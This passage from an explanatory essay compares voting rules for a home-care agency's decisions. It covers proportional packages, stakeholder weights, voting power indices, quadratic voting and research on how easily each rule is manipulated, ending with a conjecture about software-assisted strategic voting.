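|---|---|---|---|
| Four application proposals | 106.25 | 0 | 106.25 |
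| Three, plus home visits | 93.5 | 49 | 142.5 |
| Two, plus home visits and emergency cover | 76.5 | 63.5 | 140 |
| Two, plus home visits and training | 76.5 | 59 | 135.5 |

("Application proposals" means the first four in the previous table, which are interchangeable because the same people approve them.)

The shrinking fractions make the result roughly proportional. A fourth application proposal would add only 51 × ¼ = 12.75 points, while home visits add 49 because they are the first winner for everyone who approves them. The choice for the last place is closer, since a third application proposal adds 51 × ⅓ = 17 points and emergency cover adds 29 × ½ = 14.5.

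Finding the best package gets harder as the list grows. There are 35 ways to choose four proposals from seven, but nearly two million to choose ten from 24. A computer can still check them all, though few residents could check its answer by hand. A common shortcut adds one proposal at a time, always taking the one that gains the most points. It finds the same package here, but it can miss the best one in other cases.

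### The method of equal shares

Dominik Peters and Piotr Skowron designed a rule that is easier to explain to someone who asks where the money went. It divides the budget equally, so each of the 100 people controls €1,000. A proposal can win only if the people who approve it can together pay for it. They split the cost equally, except that anyone who can't afford a full share pays whatever they have left. At each step the rule funds the proposal with the smallest full share per supporter.

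1. An application proposal costs each of its 51 supporters about €490, less than any other proposal would cost its supporters. The rule funds one.
2. The same people can afford a second on the same terms, and are left with about €20 each.
3. Home visits cost each of the 49 recipients and caseworkers about €510, which leaves them about €490 each.
4. Nobody can buy anything else. The supporters of emergency cover have about €14,200 between them, the supporters of training about €9,800, and the applicants and budget staff about €1,000.

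The agency still has €25,000, so it needs a way to fill the last place. It could fund the remaining proposal with the most approvals, which would be a third application proposal and give the same package as proportional approval voting. Or it could rerun the count with larger and larger hypothetical shares until a fourth proposal fits. That happens at about €1,372 each, when the recipients can afford emergency cover. A third application proposal would need about €1,471. Both methods are reasonable, but they help different people, so the agency has to announce one before it sees any ballots.

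The choice of method matters more when costs vary. In participatory budgeting, the usual method is to fund proposals in order of votes, skipping any that no longer fit the budget. Suppose 52 of the 100 people approve a new call centre that costs €90,000. Under the usual method it would be funded first, and the remaining €10,000 wouldn't pay for any of the seven smaller proposals. Under equal shares, the call centre's supporters control only €52,000, so they can't buy it, and the money goes to smaller proposals. This protects the other 48 people, but a majority can't get a large project unless enough other people approve it.

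Both rules give voters a reason to hide some of their approvals. If 19 of the 20 caseworkers leave home visits unmarked, proportional approval voting funds two application proposals plus home visits and training, for a total of 126 points. The caseworkers get their training and still get the visits, because the recipients support them. Peters proved that when there are three or more places, any rule that gives even weakly proportional results and doesn't waste places on proposals nobody supports will sometimes reward people for leaving out proposals they like. Taking the most-approved proposals avoids this problem if people care only about how many of their approved proposals win, but that method left 49 people with nothing.

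### Results from cities

Wieliczka in Poland and Aarau in Switzerland both used equal shares to divide a participatory budget in 2023. Aarau's residents distributed points among projects instead of approving them, which the method also allows. Evangelos Pournaras and colleagues compared Aarau's result with the projects the usual count would have selected from the same ballots. Equal shares funded more projects with the same money, and the winners represented more parts of the city and a wider range of preferences.

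Part of this is arithmetic, since a rule that makes expensive projects harder to fund will tend to fund more cheap ones. The number of winning projects is therefore weak evidence that residents are better off. The wider range of people who got something they voted for is better evidence, because the method is meant to achieve that. The Zurich students in Yang and colleagues' experiment also judged equal shares fairer than the usual count, though they were voting on a fictional budget.

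### A package or a single choice

A proportional package suits the €100,000 because the proposals are compatible and each group can benefit from its own part. It would work even better if the agency held a similar vote every year, since a group too small to win anything this time could carry its unspent share forward.

The choice between A, B and C is different. The agency can't let the system decide an applicant's hours and also let a caseworker decide them. Someone could propose a division, such as using A for routine renewals and B for new applicants, but that would be a fourth proposal, and the agency would have to compare it with the other three. It needs one winner that binds everyone. (A later section considers the same choice in AI, where agree-or-disagree voting on the Polis platform can produce a list of statements and developers could adopt several constitutions instead of one.)

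An agency could combine the two votes by offering recipients home visits and emergency cover in return for accepting A. That is a reasonable bargain if the recipients agree to it, but if the majority imposes it, a recipient who loses ten hours of help a week won't get them back from a visit beforehand.

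## Giving stakeholders different weights

The agency could give the recipients' votes more weight instead of compensating them for accepting A. If each of the 29 recipients counts as 1.2 voters, B beats A by 54.8 to 51 and C by 70.8 to 35, so B replaces A as the Condorcet winner. Any weight above 31/29, or about 1.07, has the same effect.

Whoever sets the weights can decide the result, so each weight needs a justification that doesn't refer to the result. The usual justifications are that some voters have more at stake, that some know more, and that some represent more people or own more. Each leads to a different formula for the weights.

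### What each voter has at stake

Brighouse and Fleurbaey argue in *Democracy and Proportionality* (2010) that power in any decision should be proportional to people's stakes in it. Equal votes are therefore right when stakes are roughly equal, as they may be in a national election. When stakes are very unequal, equal votes give people the decision barely affects control over those with the most to lose. The principle also explains why a town's residents decide local matters and everyone else has a weight of zero.

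They support this with the theorem mentioned in the first section. Let I(X) measure how well a person's interests fare under proposal X, and let f be a function that can give extra importance to people who are badly off. In the contest between X and Y, each person's vote has weight |f(I(X)) − f(I(Y))|. If everyone votes for the proposal that serves them better, X wins exactly when the sum of f(I(X)) over all voters is larger than the sum of f(I(Y)). This ranks the proposals by a single total, so there can be no cycles.

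Each stakeholder's weight has to depend on which two proposals are being compared. A recipient who could lose ten hours of care under A, but would hardly notice the difference between B and C, should get a large weight when A is compared with B and a small one when B is compared with C.

If f is the square root, someone whose well-being drops from 9 to 4 gets a weight of 3 − 2 = 1. So does someone who drops from 100 to 81, although that person loses 19 units rather than 5. Angell and Huseby (2020), in *The All Affected Principle, and the Weighting of Votes*, accept weighting by stakes but object to this priority for the worse off. One objection is that a poor person whom the decision barely affects could outweigh a comfortable one whose plans depend on it. This objection doesn't fit the theorem, since a drop from 9 to 8.9 gets a weight of only about 0.017. Their stronger objection is that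 people disagree about what justice requires, and these weights would build one answer into the vote before anyone had voted on it.

Even without the priority, someone has to decide which interests count and how much. Angell and Huseby admit that collecting the information could be difficult and intrusive. Another objection is that people with more property would get more votes. They reply that the strength of an interest doesn't depend on the sum of money involved, so a small group about to lose a place central to its way of life can outweigh a billionaire's investment. They concede that some rich people would still have more influence than some poor ones.

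Brighouse and Fleurbaey argue that officials who can measure stakes still have reason to hold a vote, because they often know how much a decision matters to someone without knowing which option she prefers. The home-care agency, for example, knows how many hours each recipient gets but not whether she would rather trust a caseworker or a machine. The hours each recipient could lose would be a defensible basis for weights, unlike people's own reports of how much they care.

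Turnout can shift some influence toward people who care more, even without formal weights. If three of A's 51 supporters don't care enough to vote, B wins 49–48. But an agency shouldn't rely on this when the people with most at stake are also the most likely to be too ill to take part. For people who can't judge their own interests, Brighouse and Fleurbaey would give the missing share of power to a suitable trustee. Conitzer and colleagues similarly suggest that dedicated representatives may have to speak for small children and animals affected by an AI system.

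### What each voter knows

Competence matters when the question has a correct answer, such as which proposal would leave fewer urgent cases unassessed. In 1982, Shmuel Nitzan and Jacob Paroush found the best weights for a choice between two answers. *Consistency of weighted majority votes* (Berend and Kontorovich, 2013) restates their result. If voters' errors are independent and neither answer is more likely in advance, a voter who is right with probability p should have a weight of log(p/(1 − p)).

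The formula comes from comparing how likely the votes would be under each answer. If someone is right 80% of the time, their vote for X is four times as likely if X is correct as if Y is. When votes are independent, these ratios multiply, and taking logarithms turns the product into a sum of weights. Someone who is right half the time gets a weight of zero, and someone who is usually wrong gets a negative weight.

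Suppose an auditor is right 80% of the time and each of ten caseworkers is right 60% of the time. The auditor's weight is log 4 ≈ 1.39 and a caseworker's is log 1.5 ≈ 0.41, so the auditor's vote counts as much as about 3.4 caseworkers' votes. Her side wins if at least four of the ten agree with her.

| Who decides | Chance of the correct answer |
|---|---|
| The auditor alone | 80.0% |
| All 11, with equal votes | 79.4% |
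| All 11, with log-odds weights | 83.3% |

The gain is modest and depends on knowing the probabilities. Berend and Kontorovich show that when these have to be estimated from past performance, no rule is best for every set of true competences. Small samples are especially risky. If the agency tests each caseworker on three past cases, anyone who gets all three right has an estimated p of 1 and an infinite weight. A caseworker who is right 60% of the time has about a 22% chance of doing this, so there is a 91% chance that at least one of the ten will. For small samples, Berend and Kontorovich analyse the more cautious weight p − ½, which avoids infinite values but can't take full advantage of one outstanding expert.

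The agency could ask judges to assess competence instead. *Towards Group Learning* (2022) models fallible judges. A judge who is right 70% of the time would put the auditor at 62% and a caseworker at 54%. The auditor would then count as about 3.1 caseworkers instead of 3.4, which makes little difference. Judges who favour people like themselves could do much more damage, because their errors don't affect everyone equally.

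Developers face the same problem when they combine answers from several language models. *Beyond Majority Voting* (Ai, Pan and colleagues, 2025) extends the formula to questions with K possible answers, where the best weight for a model with accuracy p is log((K − 1)p/(1 − p)). Measuring p requires questions with known answers, which are expensive to collect, so the paper estimates it from how the models' answers are related to one another. The resulting weights beat majority voting in the paper's tests. Agreement is risky evidence of accuracy, though, because models that learned the same mistake will also agree.

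None of this justifies giving the auditor extra votes on the choice between A, B and C. Brighouse and Fleurbaey point out that expertise doesn't give anyone the right to represent other people's interests. An expert can legitimately have more influence by persuading people before they vote. The agency could use a weighted rule to combine the auditor's and caseworkers' estimates of the number of missed cases, and publish the result. Everyone would then vote on the proposals with weights that ignore expertise.

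### Weight and power

A voter with twice the weight doesn't necessarily have twice the influence. Suppose the four groups in the home-care case vote as blocs of 36, 15, 29 and 20 votes, and a motion needs 51 to pass. The Banzhaf index measures a bloc's power by counting the winning coalitions that would lose without that bloc.

| Winning coalition | Votes | Critical blocs |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants, budget staff | 51 | Both |
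| Applicants, recipients | 65 | Both |
| Applicants, caseworkers | 56 | Both |
| Applicants, budget staff, recipients | 80 | Applicants |
| Applicants, budget staff, caseworkers | 71 | Applicants |
| Applicants, recipients, caseworkers | 85 | Applicants |
| Budget staff, recipients, caseworkers | 64 | All three |
| All four | 100 | None |

The applicants are critical six times and each of the other groups twice. The applicants therefore have 50% of the power with 36% of the votes. The other groups have 16.7% of the power each, so the 15 budget staff have as much power as the 29 recipients.

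If the recipients again have a weight of 1.2 and a proposal needs a majority of the new total of 105.8, the applicants and budget staff can no longer win together, because they have only 51 votes. The budget staff are never critical, so their power falls to zero, and the other three groups have a third each. The caseworkers' power has doubled although their weight is unchanged.

Nassau County, New York, spent decades in court over this problem. Its Board of Supervisors used weighted votes from 1917. *Franklin v. Krause* (New York Supreme Court, 1972) explains that one earlier version of the system barred any town from casting more than half the votes, although most of the county's residents lived in Hempstead. *Jackson v. Nassau County Bd. of Sup'rs* (US District Court for the Eastern District of New York, 1993) gives the figures for the system the board adopted in 1982, in which Hempstead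 had two supervisors.

| Municipality | Share of population | Votes | Share of power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hempstead | 55.9% | 30 + 28 | 53.9% |
| Oyster Bay | 23.1% | 22 | 21.2% |
| North Hempstead | 16.5% | 15 | 17.3% |
| Long Beach | 2.6% | 7 | 5.8% |
| Glen Cove | 1.9% | 6 | 1.9% |

A motion needed 65 of the 108 votes. If a simple majority of 55 had been enough, Hempstead's supervisors could have passed any motion by themselves. Long Beach had one more vote than Glen Cove but three times the power. Glen Cove, with six votes, was critical in only one coalition, the one it formed with Long Beach, Oyster Bay and Hempstead's presiding supervisor.

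These figures treat Hempstead's two supervisors as independent. If they always voted together, Hempstead would have 70% of the power, Glen Cove none, and the other three 10% each. The index also treats every combination of votes as equally likely, as if each member tossed a coin. Political allies don't vote that way, so the index describes the voting system better than it predicts what a particular board will do.

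In a 1989 case about a New York City board, the US Supreme Court called the Banzhaf approach an unrealistic test of whether citizens have an equal voice in electing representatives. The 1993 litigation ended Nassau's system, and a 19-district legislature replaced its board in 1996. But in *Roxbury Taxpayers v. Delaware County Bd. of Sup'rs* (1995), the judge in the US District Court for the Northern District of New York did not accept that all weighted voting is unconstitutional.

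The agency needs to know whether the groups will vote as blocs. Brighouse and Fleurbaey note that weight is a reasonable measure of power in a large electorate, and they would make weights, rather than power indices, proportional to stakes. If 100 people vote separately, giving the recipients 20% more weight gives them roughly 20% more power. If four delegates vote on behalf of their groups, the agency should calculate each group's share of power before it adopts the weights.

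### How many people a voter represents or how much they own

If the four groups do send delegates, the British scientist Lionel Penrose gave a reason in 1946 to weight each delegate by the square root of the group's membership rather than by the membership itself. If the n people in a group vote as if by coin toss, the chance that a given member's vote decides how their delegate votes is about √(2/(πn)), or 8% in a group of 100 and 4% in a group of 400. A group four times as large therefore needs a delegate with twice the power to give each member the same influence.

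Kurz, Maaser and Napel (2015), in *On the Democratic Weights of Nations*, reach the same square-root rule for decisions along a range, such as how much to spend, if voters' preferences are independent. They also find that polarization between groups quickly makes proportional weights fairer. *Standard Voting Power Indexes Do Not Work* gives evidence from American and European elections that a voter's chance of being decisive falls roughly as 1/n rather than 1/√n, where n is the number of voters.

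Proportional weights are the better choice in the home-care case because polarization is extreme, with everyone in a group having the same ranking. The square roots of 36, 15, 29 and 20 are about 6.00, 3.87, 5.39 and 4.47. With these as weights, A would beat B by 9.873 to 9.857, a margin too small to be a basis for deciding anyone's care. The power shares wouldn't change, because the same coalitions would win.

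Companies usually allocate votes by shares, which Brighouse and Fleurbaey cite as a familiar example of power in proportion to stakes. Blockchain-based organizations often do the same with tokens. Ownership is easy to verify, but it is only one kind of stake. An employee who could lose her job, or a customer who depends on a service, may have no vote. People can also gain votes by buying more shares or tokens.

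Concentrated ownership produces even more concentrated power. If one holder has 40% of the tokens and four others have 15% each, the large holder has about 64% of the Banzhaf power, and a holder with more than half the tokens has all of it. Chainalysis, a company that analyses blockchain data, reported in 2022 that fewer than 1% of token holders had 90% of the voting power across several large organizations of this kind. This figure is based on token holdings, so it doesn't show who actually votes or whether large holders vote together.

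Giving each account votes equal to the square root of its tokens would reduce large holders' advantage if they couldn't split their tokens between accounts. Someone with 10,000 tokens in one account would get 100 votes, but would get 1,000 by dividing them equally among 100 accounts.

### Quadratic voting

Quadratic voting lets people choose their own weights by giving each person a budget of credits to buy votes with. Buying v votes costs v² credits, so one vote costs 1 credit, two cost 4 and ten cost 100. A person who has v votes can buy one more for 2v + 1 credits. A voter keeps buying until the next vote costs more than its value to her, which is her stake multiplied by the chance that the vote will decide the result. If that chance is the same for everyone, a person with ten times as much at stake buys about ten times as many votes.

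In an earlier example, 51 people would each gain 1 unit of well-being from A and 49 would each lose 10. If each person in the first group buys 1 vote and each person in the second buys 10, B wins by 490 to 51, which matches the total loss and gain in well-being from A. If the price of v votes were v credits, someone with a slightly larger stake would have reason to keep buying long after others had stopped, and a few people could dominate the vote.

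This works only if people have a reason to save credits. If everyone has 100 credits and there is only one decision, they all spend everything on ten votes each, and A wins 510–490. Using real money solves that problem but gives more influence to people who can spare it. Giving people credits to use across several decisions is fairer, but a recipient whose life depends on all of them has to divide her credits among them, while a member of the budget staff who cares about only one can spend every credit on it. Angell and Huseby make a related criticism of plans that give everyone the same total voting power to divide among decisions. They think a person's weight on a decision should depend only on how much it affects her.

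The rising price also works as intended only if people act alone and under one name. Suppose Ann cares only about one proposal and Ben only about another. Acting alone, each spends 100 credits on ten votes. If they agree to spend 50 credits each on both proposals, each proposal gets about 14.1 votes. Ann can get the same 14.1 votes without Ben if she can register twice and split her credits between the accounts. With 100 accounts, she gets 100 votes. Checking identities can prevent false accounts, but it can't stop friends or organized groups from trading votes. A secret ballot makes those trades harder to enforce, though people who trust each other may still make them.

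Quadratic voting therefore works better for ranking many priorities, with voters the agency can identify, than for making a single contentious choice. Applicants and recipients who already belong to organized groups could easily coordinate their votes.

### Setting and testing the weights

Someone still has to choose the weights. Voting on them requires another voting rule, and each group has a reason to ask for more weight. *WeBuildAI* (2019), a project by Min Kyung Lee and colleagues, asked stakeholders how much weight each group should have in an algorithm it designed for a charity that matches food donations with organizations that can use them. Donors, volunteers, recipient organizations and staff helped build models of their own preferences, and the models then cast weighted votes on where each donation should go.

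This method is more open than leaving the weights to a programmer, but it is easier to use when people share a purpose, as those helping a food charity largely do. In the home-care case, both sides could see that 1.07 was enough to change the winner. The agency could ask everyone to weight every group but their own, then take each group's median weight, though allied groups could still favour one another. If the groups are already in dispute, it would be better to have an outside body set the weights.

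The agency should fix the weights before anyone has seen the ballots, and preferably before the list of proposals is final. Fixing them early isn't enough protection, because people can often guess how each group will vote. The agency should also publish the evidence for each weight and a formula that would apply to future votes, such as one based on the hours each group could lose. A formula is harder to adjust to favor one result than a set of numbers is.

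After the vote, the agency should report how much a weight would have to change to produce a different winner. The table shows the smallest increase in a single group's weight that would do this, starting from equal votes.

| Rule | Winner | Weight above which the winner changes | New winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairwise majority | A | Recipients, 1.07 | B |
| Borda points | B | Applicants, 1.33 | A |
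| Approvals | C | Applicants, 1.36 | A |

Several weights may be wrong at once. If each of the four is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0.8 and 1.2, independently of the others, A remains the pairwise winner about 62% of the time. B remains the Borda winner about 91% of the time, and C the approval winner about 99%. (This tests only the weights, not where people draw the line for approval.)

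If the agency can't justify its weights more precisely than that, it shouldn't present A's pairwise win, or B's after a small adjustment, as a clear mandate. It could treat the vote as a tie and use a tie-break announced in advance, or require a larger majority before a machine may decide anyone's hours. Without good evidence that stakes differ, equal weights are easiest to defend, because no group has to accept another group's estimate of how much it matters.

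## Testing how easily each rule is manipulated

A published formula stops the agency from adjusting the weights to suit a result, but voters can still adjust their ballots. *Strategic Voting and Nomination* (Green-Armytage, 2013) distinguishes two basic ways to do this. Voters can compromise, by moving a proposal up their ballots to make it win, or bury a proposal, by moving it down to stop it from winning.

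### One manipulation for each rule

The table uses the original home-care preferences and the cyclic version, in which three of the budget staff rank CAB instead of ACB.

| Rule | Preferences | Honest winner | What a group can do | New winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Borda | Original | B | 13 to 17 of the 36 applicants rank B last | A |
| Approval | Original | C | 14 or 15 of the budget staff leave C blank | A |
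| Any Condorcet rule | Original | A | Nothing | – |
| Instant runoff | Original | A | Nothing | – |
| Minimax | Cyclic | B | Two of the three CAB voters rank A first | A |
| Instant runoff | Cyclic | A | Four of the 29 recipients rank C first | C |

Under Borda, applicants can manipulate the result by burying B, but this can backfire. If 18 applicants do it, A and C tie at 102 points. If 19 do, C wins, and C is the applicants' last choice. An applicant who wants to bury B therefore has to know roughly how many others are doing the same.

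The budget staff face no such limit under approval voting, but whether they should leave C blank still depends on which proposal they think is ahead. A simple strategy once scores are announced, similar to what Laslier's simulated voters did, is to approve every proposal you prefer to the leader, and the leader too if you prefer it to the runner-up. Suppose everyone follows this strategy after each count.

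| Count | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 51 | 29 | 64 |
| Second | 51 | 65 | 49 |
| Third | 51 | 49 | 35 |
| Fourth | 51 | 49 | 49 |

After the first count, the applicants also approve B to stop C from winning, and B wins the second count. B's closest rival is now A, so they stop approving B. A leads from the third count on, since 51 people prefer it to either alternative. Strategic approval leads the group to the Condorcet winner, but an agency that stopped after one or two counts would have adopted something else.

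Under a Condorcet rule, A's 49 opponents can do nothing in the original case because they already rank A last. In the cyclic version, two CAB voters can turn C's 52–48 win over A into a 50–50 tie by ranking A above C. A is then unbeaten and wins, and both voters prefer A to B. Green-Armytage proves that compromising never works against a Condorcet winner under a Condorcet rule. In a cycle, a majority always prefers some other proposal to the winner and can elect it by ranking it first.

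But burying can defeat a Condorcet winner. In an example from Green-Armytage, 49 of 100 voters rank XYZ, 24 rank YXZ, 24 rank YZX and 3 rank ZYX. X wins under plurality with 49 votes, unless the three supporters of Z compromise by voting for Y. Y wins under Borda or minimax if everyone votes honestly. But if the 49 supporters of X rank Y last, Z beats Y 52–48, which creates a cycle. X then wins under minimax because it has the smallest defeat, 51–49 against Y, and it also wins under Borda.

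Burying Y works under Borda if at least 27 of X's 49 supporters do it, but under minimax all 49 must. It has no effect under instant runoff, because the lower rankings on a ballot aren't counted unless its first choice is eliminated. Y wins the last round 51–49 however X's supporters rank the proposals below X.

### Comparing rules that all fail somewhere

The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem doesn't show which of these rules is easiest to manipulate, because it applies equally to a rule that can be manipulated in one vote in a million and a rule that can be manipulated in half of them.

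Comparing Borda and plurality profile by profile doesn't show which is more manipulable, because each can be manipulated in some profiles where the other can't. In the original home-care case, groups can manipulate Borda, but they can't manipulate plurality because A has a majority of first places. The reverse is true when 40 voters rank XZY, 31 rank YZX and 29 rank ZYX. Plurality elects X, but the 31 can elect Z, which they prefer to X, by voting for it. Borda elects Z with 129 points, and no group can elect a proposal it prefers to Z by changing its votes.

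In *Comparing the Manipulability of Approval Voting and Borda*, Teplova and Ianovski applied this test to manipulation by single voters. They studied rules that give one point to each of a voter's top k proposals, and versions of Borda that award points only to the top k. They could not rank any two rules of the first kind, and they could rank those of the second kind only when there were exactly two voters. Any useful comparison therefore has to count or weigh the failures, which researchers have done in several ways.

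| Measure | What it asks | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Share of manipulable profiles | How often could someone gain by misreporting? | Whether they would notice the chance or manage to use it |
| Coalition size | How many voters have to act together? | How often the chance arises at all |
| Information needed | How much must they know about other ballots? | How much they already know from the dispute itself |
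| Expected gain | How much does strategy pay on average, including when it backfires? | Harm to everyone else |
| Computational difficulty | How much work does it take to find the right ballot? | That a problem can be hard in the worst case and easy in most |

The number of voters needed to manipulate a rule and how often manipulation is possible can rank rules differently. In the home-care case, two voters are enough to manipulate minimax and Borda takes 13, so minimax looks more fragile by coalition size. But minimax is manipulable only in the cyclic version of the case, and most votes don't produce cycles.

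Even the most common measure, the share of manipulable profiles, depends on which profiles the researcher considers likely. Teplova and Ianovski warn against generalizing from figures for particular numbers of voters and candidates. In the master's thesis *The Limits of Vulnerability to Manipulation as an Argument for Electoral Reform*, Laiho (2026) reasonably adds that anyone who uses such a figure to recommend a rule should also explain what is wrong with strategic voting and show that the figure measures that wrong. Laiho reports Aki Lehtinen's argument that strategic voting lets people show how strongly they feel, which a ranking doesn't otherwise show. Burying is harder to defend than compromising because it works by giving the agency false information about a proposal that many people like.

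### Groups that know every ballot

Green-Armytage measured how often a group could change the winner to someone all its members preferred, if they knew every other ballot and coordinated perfectly. One source of preferences was a series of American election surveys from 1968 to 2008, in which people rated politicians from 0 to 100. Each set of politicians from one year served as an imaginary election. The table gives the percentage of elections that a group could manipulate.

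| Rule | Three candidates, any strategy | Compromising alone | Burying alone | Six candidates, any strategy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approval | 58% | 22% | 50% | 88% |
| Borda | 55% | 20% | 30% | 92% |
| Plurality | 29% | 29% | 0% | 70% |
| Minimax | 28% | 1% | 21% | 57% |
| Instant runoff | 3% | 2% | 0% | 22% |

(The middle two columns are also for three candidates.)

These manipulations are usually simple. Across all the rules Green-Armytage studied, a group could succeed in 94–97% of the vulnerable elections just by ranking its preferred alternative first and the honest winner last. Under instant runoff, however, that strategy worked in only 60–77% of vulnerable elections, perhaps because many of the rest require a group to give first places to a weak rival, so that its preferred alternative faces an easy opponent in the last round.

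A later study, *Statistical Evaluation of Voting Rules* (Green-Armytage, Tideman and Cosman, 2015), tested many more rules (54) but with only three candidates. It used 126,637 imaginary elections built from German surveys. A group could manipulate 2% of the elections under instant runoff, 15% under minimax, 23% under plurality, 28% under approval and 38% under Borda. The minimax figure is about half what the American surveys gave, so the exact percentages are not very reliable, but the order of the rules is almost the same in both. Instant runoff and its close relatives were also the hardest for a group to manipulate in simulations using ballots from 162 American elections and film ratings by Netflix users.

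Green-Armytage and colleagues highlight a rule that elects the Condorcet winner if there is one and otherwise uses instant runoff. With three candidates, it resists manipulation by groups exactly as well as instant runoff does. When everyone voted honestly, it also chose the candidate with the highest total rating slightly more often, in 95.2% of elections compared with 94.5%. For an agency, the stronger reason to adopt it is that it never eliminates a proposal that would beat each of the others head to head.

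### One voter with partial information

A member of a small committee usually has to decide alone how to vote, without seeing the other ballots. In *Learning to Manipulate Under Limited Information*, Holliday, Kristoffersen and Pacuit (2025) tested how well a computer could manipulate elections under this constraint. They trained more than 100,000 neural networks, which are programs that learn from examples, on eight voting rules. The simulated elections had 5 to 21 voters and three to six candidates, and every voter except the one controlled by the network voted honestly.

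Each network received one voter's values for the candidates and one kind of information about everyone's preferences, such as the first-choice totals or only the winner of each head-to-head contest. It then chose a ranking to submit. Holliday and colleagues measured how much better or worse off the voter was than with an honest ballot, as a share of the gap between the voter's best and worst outcomes. They also tried 26 network sizes, reasoning that a rule is harder to manipulate if only a large network can learn to manipulate it.

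Borda was highly manipulable, and even small networks could learn to manipulate it. Minimax and Split Cycle were the least manipulable of the eight rules overall. In one of the three models of preferences, which places voters and candidates in a two-dimensional space, even the best networks couldn't gain by manipulating either rule. Instant runoff was also hard for networks with limited information to manipulate, although a voter who knew every ballot could gain quite a lot by manipulating it.

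Both kinds of study find Borda easy to manipulate, but they differ on whether instant runoff or minimax is safest, because the group studies measure what voters can achieve together and the neural-network study measures what one voter can achieve alone. Minimax is open to burying, which usually takes a large group. In the example with X, Y and Z, all 49 supporters of X had to bury Y, and none of them could have achieved anything alone, so that election counts as manipulable only in the group studies.

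Part of the difference also comes from how much information a manipulator needs. A network given only the winner of an honest vote got 30–40% of the best possible gain under instant runoff. Under minimax and Split Cycle, its gain was close to zero or negative.

An agency should therefore consider who is likely to manipulate the vote. If its panel members don't know one another and vote in private, minimax is a good choice. In the home-care case, the applicants and recipients already have organized groups, so the evidence on coalitions is more relevant, and it favours instant runoff or the combined rule. Neither body of evidence supports using Borda when people have a lot at stake.

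### What people do with the chance

The simulations show what voters could gain, but real people may not see the opportunity or may prefer to be honest. *The Problem of the Divided Majority* (Granic, 2016) reports laboratory elections with 336 participants in groups of seven. They voted by approval, Borda or plurality, and each group held eight elections in a row with the same preferences.

Three of the seven participants shared a favourite among four options, but the other four ranked it last and were split between two other favourites. The remaining option was everyone's second choice and the Condorcet winner. It earned each participant 80 points, compared with 100 for a favourite and 40 for a last choice, and gave the group the highest total. Participants knew everyone's preferences in half of the sessions, and only their own preferences and the results of earlier elections in the other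 half.

| Share of elections won | Approval | Borda | Plurality |
|---|---|---|---|
| By the compromise, preferences known | 75% | 73% | 54% |
| By the compromise, preferences unknown | 62% | 72% | 9% |
| By the minority's favourite, preferences known | 17% | 7% | 35% |
| By the minority's favourite, preferences unknown | 24% | 9% | 47% |

Under plurality, the compromise can win only if people vote for it instead of their favourites. They did this far more often when they knew that others would accept the compromise, and this strategic voting made the group better off. Under Borda, honest ballots elect the compromise, so strategic voting could only reduce the group's total benefit. The compromise won nearly three quarters of the time even when everyone had the information needed to bury it by ranking it lower than they honestly would.

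This is some evidence that Borda is less vulnerable to manipulation in practice than in simulations. But the participants were students playing for small sums, and the compromise paid all of them nearly as much as their favourite. In the home-care case, 49 people rank A last and may lose help they depend on, so they have much more reason to vote strategically.

In the best-known field case, Kiribati's parliament has used a form of Borda to nominate candidates for president, and in 1991 its members reportedly ranked popular rivals low enough to keep them off the ballot. Members of a parliament know one another's views, belong to factions and care who wins. One episode can't show how often this happens, but it shows that organized groups may exploit the rule when the outcome matters enough to them.

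### Defences

The agency could keep interim counts secret. In the neural-network study, a voter who knew only who would win each head-to-head matchup could gain by voting insincerely under all eight rules in two of the three preference models. First-choice totals were much less useful. With six candidates, they helped little against any rule except plurality, though with three they helped somewhat against several. So if the agency publishes a poll before the vote, it should leave out the head-to-head results, and with only three proposals it should probably publish nothing.

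Keeping counts secret has a drawback, because voters also use information to find a compromise. In Granic's experiment, this drawback was large under plurality and negligible under Borda, which is also the rule that manipulators exploit most easily. Secrecy therefore makes most sense with Borda, but it can't hide what people already know. Any applicant who has followed the argument over care hours knows that B is the main rival to A.

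If the agency draws one ballot at random and adopts its first choice, nobody can gain by naming anything but their real favourite. In the home-care case, A would have a 51% chance, B 29% and C 20%. But in the German survey data, this method chose the candidate with the highest total rating only 52% of the time, while most other rules did so in about 95% of elections. That is a large drawback for a decision the agency makes only once.

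Larger panels protect against lone manipulators, since one ballot rarely decides a big vote, but they don't protect against groups. When Green-Armytage increased the electorate from 9 to 2,559 in a spatial model with three candidates, the share of manipulable elections rose from 37% to 45% under Borda and from 14% to 20% under minimax. Under instant runoff, it fell from 5% to 3%. The group needed is much bigger in a large electorate, though, and 1,300 applicants would have more trouble than 13 agreeing on a plan and keeping it secret.

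Shortening the list of proposals does more to prevent manipulation than enlarging the panel. In Green-Armytage's survey results, every rule became more vulnerable as the number of candidates grew from three to six. In a spatial model with 30 candidates, the simple strategy of ranking one candidate first and the winner under honest voting last would work in 72% of elections, even under instant runoff.

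When people's preferences on a question are single-peaked, the agency can use the median rule from the first section. Suppose it has adopted A and asks five people how many days applicants should have to appeal. They want 10, 20, 30, 60 and 90. The average is 42, and the person who wants 90 can raise it to 84 by asking for 300. The median is 30 whether she says 90 or 300.

Teplova and Ianovski object that no real set of preferences is single-peaked, and in the home-care case the budget staff already break the pattern. Their objection rules out a guarantee against manipulation for a choice like the one between A, B and C. It is less serious for a deadline or a budget, where most people's preferences will be close to single-peaked and a few exceptions don't make the median easy to manipulate.

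### When software fills in the ballot

Some of these defences rely on strategic voting being difficult, but it is already easy for one voter who knows all the other ballots. A program can try every ranking and see which gives the best result, since there are only six rankings of three proposals and 720 of six. An AI assistant would make more difference when the voter has partial information or when a group has to coordinate.

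Holliday and colleagues have shown that software can handle the first of these problems on a small scale. Their networks, simple by current standards, learned to profitably manipulate Nanson's rule, which repeatedly eliminates proposals with below-average Borda scores. Finding a successful manipulation of that rule is NP-hard when the number of proposals can grow, so no known method is fast in every case. This worst-case difficulty gave no protection in votes with three to six candidates, so an agency shouldn't count on it.

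Each network in the experiment trained only on artificial preferences, for one rule and one size of election. The method becomes impractical beyond six candidates because it has to score every ranking separately. Holliday and colleagues leave open what would happen if groups of voters, or all voters, used such tools.

The following account of groups is therefore conjecture, though the home-care numbers make it plausible. Burying B under Borda is difficult mainly because the applicants must limit the number who do it to 17. A shared assistant could tell 15 of them to rank B last and the other 21 to vote honestly. The caseworkers, who prefer B to A, could then use their own assistant. With 15 applicants burying B, A leads B by 102 to 99, but four caseworkers could put B back in the lead by ranking it above C. Each side would be guessing at the other's plan, and if either guessed wrong, a proposal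 that neither wanted could win.

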